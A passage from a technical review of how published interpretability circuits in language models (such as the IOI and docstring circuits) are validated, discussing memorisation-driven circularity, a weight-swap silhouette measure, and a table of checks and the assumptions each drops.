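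This is a severe form of the circularity problem, because a model that has memorized the paper can reproduce any mistake in it, whatever experiments it runs. An agent's agreement with a published circuit is informative only if the agent could not have learned the answer, for instance because the analysis was never published or appeared after its training data ended. Haklay and colleagues also gave the agent the list of components, so their study did not test whether the agent would have found the same heads itself.

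One proposed measure needs no human labels. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output. The distance between two heads is therefore the change in output after swapping the weights that determine where each head attends and, separately, the weights that determine what it copies. A silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

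For IOI, Wang and colleagues' classes scored 0.21, random groups scored −0.28, and the agent's groups averaged 0.03. The published groups also beat random ones on the four other tasks that Haklay and colleagues tested, though on one of them the score was only 0.02. These scores support the published roles without using counterfactual prompts, but they apply only to heads already in the circuit and to prompts from the original task.

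Human re-analysis would avoid the memory problem only if the analysts had not read the earlier work, and even then they might disagree because their methods differed. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study found both partly correct, but the first two had used methods that made their results impossible to compare directly.

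### The assumptions that each check drops

Every check below that tests individual heads still uses at least one of patching, the counterfactual prompts and the task templates. The duplicated-name test uses none of them, but it tests only the general algorithm.

| Check | Assumptions dropped | Assumptions kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACC++ | Patching, counterfactual prompts, one circuit for all prompts | IOI templates; a patching-derived answer key | High overlap with the references; different signals for the two name orders |
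| Information flow routes | Patching; counterfactual prompts, unless used for contrast | Task templates; fixed attention weights | Mostly the published IOI heads, plus some generic ones |
| Contextual decomposition | Patching as the measure of importance | ABC averages; ablation when pruning; a patching-derived answer key | Average AUC of 97%; appears to miss the docstring heads that patching missed |
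| Dictionary features | Patching, counterfactual prompts, whole heads as units | Fixed attention patterns | Tested on Othello, not on a reference circuit |
| Duplicated names, full model | Patching, counterfactual prompts, original templates | The proposed algorithm | Errors rose as predicted, but less than the simple algorithm implies |
| Duplicated names, circuit alone | Original templates | Path patching, mean ablation | Same 26 heads, but the published circuit beats the model by an artefact |
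| Adversarial evaluation | Matched pairs, reliance on averages | Resample ablation, task templates | IOI and docstring circuits often fail; greater-than holds up better |
| Random circuits | The answer key | Ablation, task prompts | CD-T's circuits beat most random ones |
| Known-answer models | A hand-found answer key | That results carry over to natural models | Some patching methods miss parts of the true circuit |
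| Weight swaps | Counterfactual prompts, human labels | The published list of heads, task prompts | Published IOI classes fit better than random groups |
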